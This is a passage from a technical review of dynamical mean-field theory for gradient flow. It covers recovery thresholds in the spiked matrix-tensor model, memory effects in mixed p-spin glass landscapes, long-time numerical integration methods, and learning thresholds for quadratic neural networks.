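where r is the total response to recent pushes. In the aging solution, μ = 2√Q″(1) and r = 1/√Q″(1). The bracket is therefore positive if Q″(0) is greater than √Q″(1). Since Q″(0) = 1/Δ₂ and Q″(1) = 1/Δ₂ + (p − 1)/Δ_p, gradient flow finds the teacher when the matrix's signal-to-noise ratio, 1/Δ₂, exceeds

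½[1 + √(1 + 4(p − 1)/Δ_p)].

For p = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, this threshold is 2. Reducing the tensor noise to Δ₃ = 0.1 raises it to 5. The lower noise gives the student more information about B, but it also increases the tensor's weight in the loss, which makes the landscape rougher and B harder to find.

The same condition follows from the landscape. At a stationary point with no overlap, the signal adds a single term to the Hessian, which lowers the curvature along B by Q″(0). Random matrix theory shows that one eigenvalue separates from the semicircle when Q″(0) exceeds √Q″(1). At a marginal minimum the semicircle already touches zero, so the separated eigenvalue is negative as soon as it appears. The minimum then becomes a saddle with a single descent direction, which leads towards the teacher.

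This second calculation also shows how fast the student escapes, which the equation for m does not, because it assumes very slow growth. The separated eigenvalue is

−[Q″(0) − √Q″(1)]²/Q″(0).

For Δ₃ = 1, it is −0.10 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.7 and −0.022 at 2.3, so the escape is nearly five times slower at 2.3. Close to the threshold, the escape time grows as the inverse square of the distance from it. Any finite integration therefore misses the slowest escapes, so locating the threshold numerically requires extrapolation.

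The formula agrees with thresholds that an earlier study estimated by integration. In the integrated curves for Δ₃ = 1, the loss settles at the marginal level for ratios of 1.5 and 1.9. For 2.3 and 2.7, it stays near that level for a while and then falls to the global minimum. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues simulated gradient flow with N = 65,535 and found very good agreement with the integrated equations.

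Counting minima gives a higher threshold. At a ratio of 2.3, the landscape still contains exponentially many minima unrelated to the teacher, and they disappear somewhere between 2.3 and 2.7. Gradient flow succeeds at a lower ratio because the minima that would trap it are the highest and most numerous, and these are the first to become saddles as the ratio increases. The lower minima survive to higher ratios, but at large N a random start almost never leads to them. Approximate message passing, the best known algorithm for this problem, needs a ratio of only 1.

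The two derivations and the numerical integration support one another. But both derivations use physicists' methods, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues describe the threshold as a conjecture from a mathematical point of view.

### Mixed landscapes that remember the start

The same memoryless assumption fails for some mixed landscapes. *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2020) studied the 3+4 model, in which f(q) = (q³ + q⁴)/2. Because its terms have different degrees, μ no longer determines the energy, and marginal minima exist over a range of energies. Knowing that gradient flow ends at a marginal minimum is therefore not enough to predict its final energy. The memoryless formula gives a single value, −71/42, or about −1.690.

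They drew starting points from thermal equilibrium at a temperature T, instead of always starting at random, and then followed gradient flow. A lower T gives starting points with lower energy, much as careful initialisation does for a network. According to the memoryless solution, the final energy should be −1.690 for every T above 0.805, the temperature at which equilibrium motion freezes.

For T above about 1, the integrated energies approached this value, with the gap shrinking roughly as t^(−0.66). For T closer to 0.805, they fell below it. Gradient flow never raises the energy, so they can't return to the predicted final value, and the result doesn't depend on extrapolation. In the pure 3-spin model, no start above the freezing temperature led to an energy below the threshold.

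The claim about memory was harder to establish because, at the lower temperatures, the correlation with the starting point fell so slowly that runs ending at t = 2,500 did not show whether it would reach zero. Folena and colleagues tried a version of the aging solution in which this correlation stays positive, but that solution exists only for T between 0.798 and 0.803 and gives the wrong response. They then combined part of the memoryless solution with a linear relation they had observed in the integrated curves. This approximation puts the onset of memory at T ≈ 0.91 and gives energies close to the numerical ones, but it does not solve the equations.

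Researchers who had studied the 3+4 model believed that random starts still obey the memoryless solution. Folena and Zamponi disagreed after studying a wider range of mixtures, which combine a term of degree 2 or 3 with another of degree up to 13. Gradient flow from random points approached marginal minima in every case, but its energy seemed to level off above the predicted value, and its correlation with the starting point seemed to stay positive. Both effects grew as the gap between the two degrees widened. In the 3+4 model they were so small that the earlier researchers could have missed them.

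For some mixtures, the memoryless formula cannot be right, however long one integrates. Take f(q) = (0.857q² + 0.143q⁹)/2, one of Folena and Zamponi's examples. The formula gives a final energy of −1.225. But an algorithm that evaluates the gradient a fixed number of times can't get below

−∫₀¹ √f″(q) dq ≈ −1.163.

Mathematicians have proved the DMFT equations for these models, so the error must be in the late-time assumption. A more elaborate version of the threshold energy removes this contradiction but still does not match the integrated curves.

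The evidence from the other mixtures depends on extrapolation. Folena and Zamponi integrated up to t = 1,500. They also expanded the solution in powers of the two times, computed between 1,000 and 2,000 coefficients, and used the series to measure the energy's decay exponents up to t ≈ 100. They used these exponents to extrapolate the energies from the integration, and acknowledged that the system's dependence on its starting point might still disappear at much later times.

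*DYNAMITE*, a later paper, gives some reason for this caution. It finds that in the 3+9 model the energy first approaches its limit roughly as t^(−1/2) and then more slowly. Folena and Zamponi's exponent for a similar mixture is 0.47, which matches only the early stage. If the decay slows later, extrapolating with the early exponent gives a final energy that is too high. The gap between the integrated and predicted energies could therefore be smaller than they estimated.

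### Integrating to a million and beyond

Runs stopped near t = 1,000 mainly for lack of memory. A uniform grid stores C and R for every pair of times, so a run 1,000 times longer needs a million times as much memory. With a step of 0.1 and 8 bytes per number, reaching t = 1,000 takes about 0.8 GB and reaching t = 10⁶ takes about 800,000 GB. *Strong ergodicity breaking in dynamical mean-field equations for mixed p-spin glasses* (Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2025) gives a higher estimate of about 10⁹ GB.

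One remedy is to lengthen the step as the system slows down. An earlier scheme periodically doubled the step and transferred the old solution to the coarser grid. Each transfer introduced an error, and in mixed models these errors eventually made the computed correlation deviate from the true one. Another scheme with a variable grid reached t = 10⁶ but was stable only for pure models at high enough final temperatures.

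Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi kept a fine grid where the functions change quickly, which happens when the two times are close together or the earlier time is near the start of the run. Between these two bands, they let the spacing grow in proportion to time, so the number of points there grows roughly linearly with the length of the run instead of quadratically. They also replaced the response with its integral over time, which is smoother.

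With this grid they followed the 3+4 model to t ≈ 10⁶, starting from equilibrium at a temperature 0.1% above freezing. The correlation with the starting point levelled off at 0.658 only after t reached about 10,000, and the earlier runs had stopped too soon to show this. The correlation with later states levelled off at higher values, so the system keeps aging within a region that shrinks over time, which physicists call strong ergodicity breaking.

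The system stays correlated with its initial state, but perturbations made in the distant past stop affecting it. In the integrated curves, a perturbation has almost no effect on the present state once the correlation between the present state and the state at the time of the perturbation has fallen below about 0.87.

This difference matters for the spiked matrix-tensor model, whose noise is also a mixed landscape. The threshold for finding the teacher may well hold even where the memoryless assumption fails. Its derivation requires marginal minima and a response that fades, and the mixed models have both. It does not use the predicted energy or require the student to forget its starting point. None of the papers discussed here tests this with the new integration methods.

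*DYNAMITE* is a general-purpose program that extends the range to t ≈ 10⁷. It fixes a grid for the ratio of the two times and adjusts the step in the later time to keep the error small. From time to time, it deletes old time slices whose removal would not noticeably change the stored functions. At late times, the computation grows only linearly with t, and the memory grows roughly as t^(1/3).

Such a program needs independent checks, because small errors accumulate over long runs. A run stays stable up to time t only if the relative errors in the memory integrals are smaller than about 1/t. The program reproduces the exact energy of the pure 2-spin model and the known response of the pure 3-spin model. But its interpolation doesn't guarantee that the response stays positive, which can sometimes cause oscillations that grow until the run fails. The method could also handle DMFT equations for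 neural networks, such as Montanari and Urbani's, which have the same structure, but its published tests are all on p-spin models.

The evidence for lasting memory is therefore numerical, and it is strong for the 3+4 model started just above freezing but weaker for random starts. Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi call for a new analytic ansatz that includes correlations with the past, and according to *DYNAMITE*, the form of the late-time response in mixed models is still unknown. Folena and Zamponi found one reason to think a solution may exist. When they changed the short-time dynamics, the late-time curves stayed the same after a rescaling of time, so a theory of the late stage might be able to ignore the short-time details.

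### Quadratic networks that forget their start

Some networks satisfy a much simpler assumption about late times. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, by Simon Martin, Giulio Biroli and Francis Bach, studies centred quadratic units trained repeatedly on a fixed data set. The teacher has κ*N units, the student has κN, and there are αN² examples, so α is now the number of examples divided by N². The labels have noise of variance Δ, and training applies weight decay of strength λ to the student's weights W.

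As in Montanari and Urbani's work, the derivation replaces the products of input components with independent Gaussian numbers. The resulting DMFT equations still contain a random matrix as large as W, and Martin, Biroli and Bach doubt that any finite set of functions could replace it. To make progress, they assume that the student reaches a steady state, in which the response to old pushes fades quickly and the random force settles to a constant. The memory integral then reduces to a constant r times the present force:

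dW/dt = 2r(Z* + √ξ G − WWᵀ)W − 2λW.

Here Z* is the teacher's matrix and G is a symmetric random matrix. This is the same matrix Riccati flow that describes training on unlimited data, except that the student now sees a noisy version of the teacher. The strength of the noise is

ξ = (ε + Δ/2)/(2α),

where ε is the squared distance between the student's matrix and the teacher's, divided by N. A larger error thus produces more noise, and the noise in turn determines the error.

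The exact solution of the flow makes this loop tractable. At the end of training, the student has kept at most the κN largest eigenvalues of Z* + √ξ G, reduced each by λ/r, and set any negative results to zero. Random matrix theory then turns the conditions on ξ and r into a few scalar equations, which must be solved numerically but don't require stepping through time.

With enough label noise and weak weight decay, the solutions show double descent as α increases. The peak is near the largest α at which the student can still fit every noisy label, as it is for a linear student. The scalar equations apply only to the end of training, so they don't describe overfitting during a run.

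Martin, Biroli and Bach tested the steady-state assumption in simulations, mostly with N = 100. The final errors, training losses and eigenvalue distributions matched the equations closely across many parameter values. For students with at least N units, the equations also agree with an independent calculation of the global minimum of the loss. Martin and colleagues considered a more general solution that allows for aging, but could not analyse its equations at large N. The good agreement in the simulations suggests that aging is absent.

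According to a stability calculation, the steady state is stable when the student is wider than a threshold that depends on the data and is often well below N. In narrower students, a few directions become more sensitive to small disturbances as N grows. Narrower students also approach the final state more slowly. At infinite N, their squared distance from it falls as 1/t, compared with 1/t³ for wider students. At finite N, the decay becomes exponential after a time of order N, so simulations with 100 inputs can't test the late stages of the infinite system. In the 3+4 model, a departure from a simple solution can take a long time to become visible.

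### How many examples recover the teacher

When the labels are noiseless and the weight decay is very weak, the scalar equations give the number of examples at which the error reaches zero. For a teacher with fewer than N units and a student with at least as many units as the teacher, the threshold is

α = κ* − κ*²/2 + ½(1 − κ*)² ∫ x(x − h) σ(x) dx,

where σ(x) = √(4 − x²)/(2π) is the semicircular density and the integral runs from the larger of h and w up to 2. Two conditions determine w and h. The area under σ above w must equal (κ − κ*)/(1 − κ*), with κ replaced by 1 for students wider than N. In addition, the integral of (x − h)σ(x) over the same range as before must equal hκ*/(1 − κ*).

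The first two terms, κ* − κ*²/2, are the number of unknowns in the teacher's matrix divided by N². If the student has exactly as many units as the teacher, the integral vanishes and the number of examples needed equals the number of unknowns. Extra units increase the number of examples needed, but only up to a certain student size. The threshold does not depend on the strengths of the teacher's units or on the student's initial weights.

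Without any weight decay, the steady-state assumption no longer works in general. If there are too few examples, many different students fit all the labels, and the one that gradient flow reaches depends on the size of the initial weights. A linear student keeps its initial weights in the frozen directions for a similar reason. Martin, Biroli and Bach therefore offer two conjectures. Let α_fit be the value of α above which, according to the scalar equations, weak weight decay no longer affects the result. It is given by the formula above with h set to zero and the integral starting at the larger of 0 and w. The first conjecture is that the same equations hold above α_fit with no weight decay at all. The second is that the student recovers the teacher at

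α = κ − κ²/2 or α = α_fit, whichever is smaller.

The quantity κ − κ²/2 counts the unknowns in the student's matrix rather than the teacher's. Both conjectures rest on simulations. For a teacher with 0.3N units, the two thresholds compare as follows:

| Student units divided by N | Examples divided by N², very weak weight decay | Examples divided by N², no weight decay (conjectured) |
|---|---|---|
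| 0.30 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 0.35 | 0.299 | 0.289 |
| 0.40 | 0.318 | 0.320 |
| 0.65 or more | 0.327 | 0.378 |

For students slightly wider than the teacher, training without weight decay needs fewer examples. For much wider students, even very weak weight decay reduces the number needed by about 13%, because it steers the student towards solutions with smaller weights.

Applying any of these results to actual quadratic networks requires a third conjecture, that the Gaussian replacement leaves the training curves unchanged at large N. Martin, Biroli and Bach outline an argument for it, and in their simulations with 150 inputs, errors and losses were very similar with and without the replacement throughout training.
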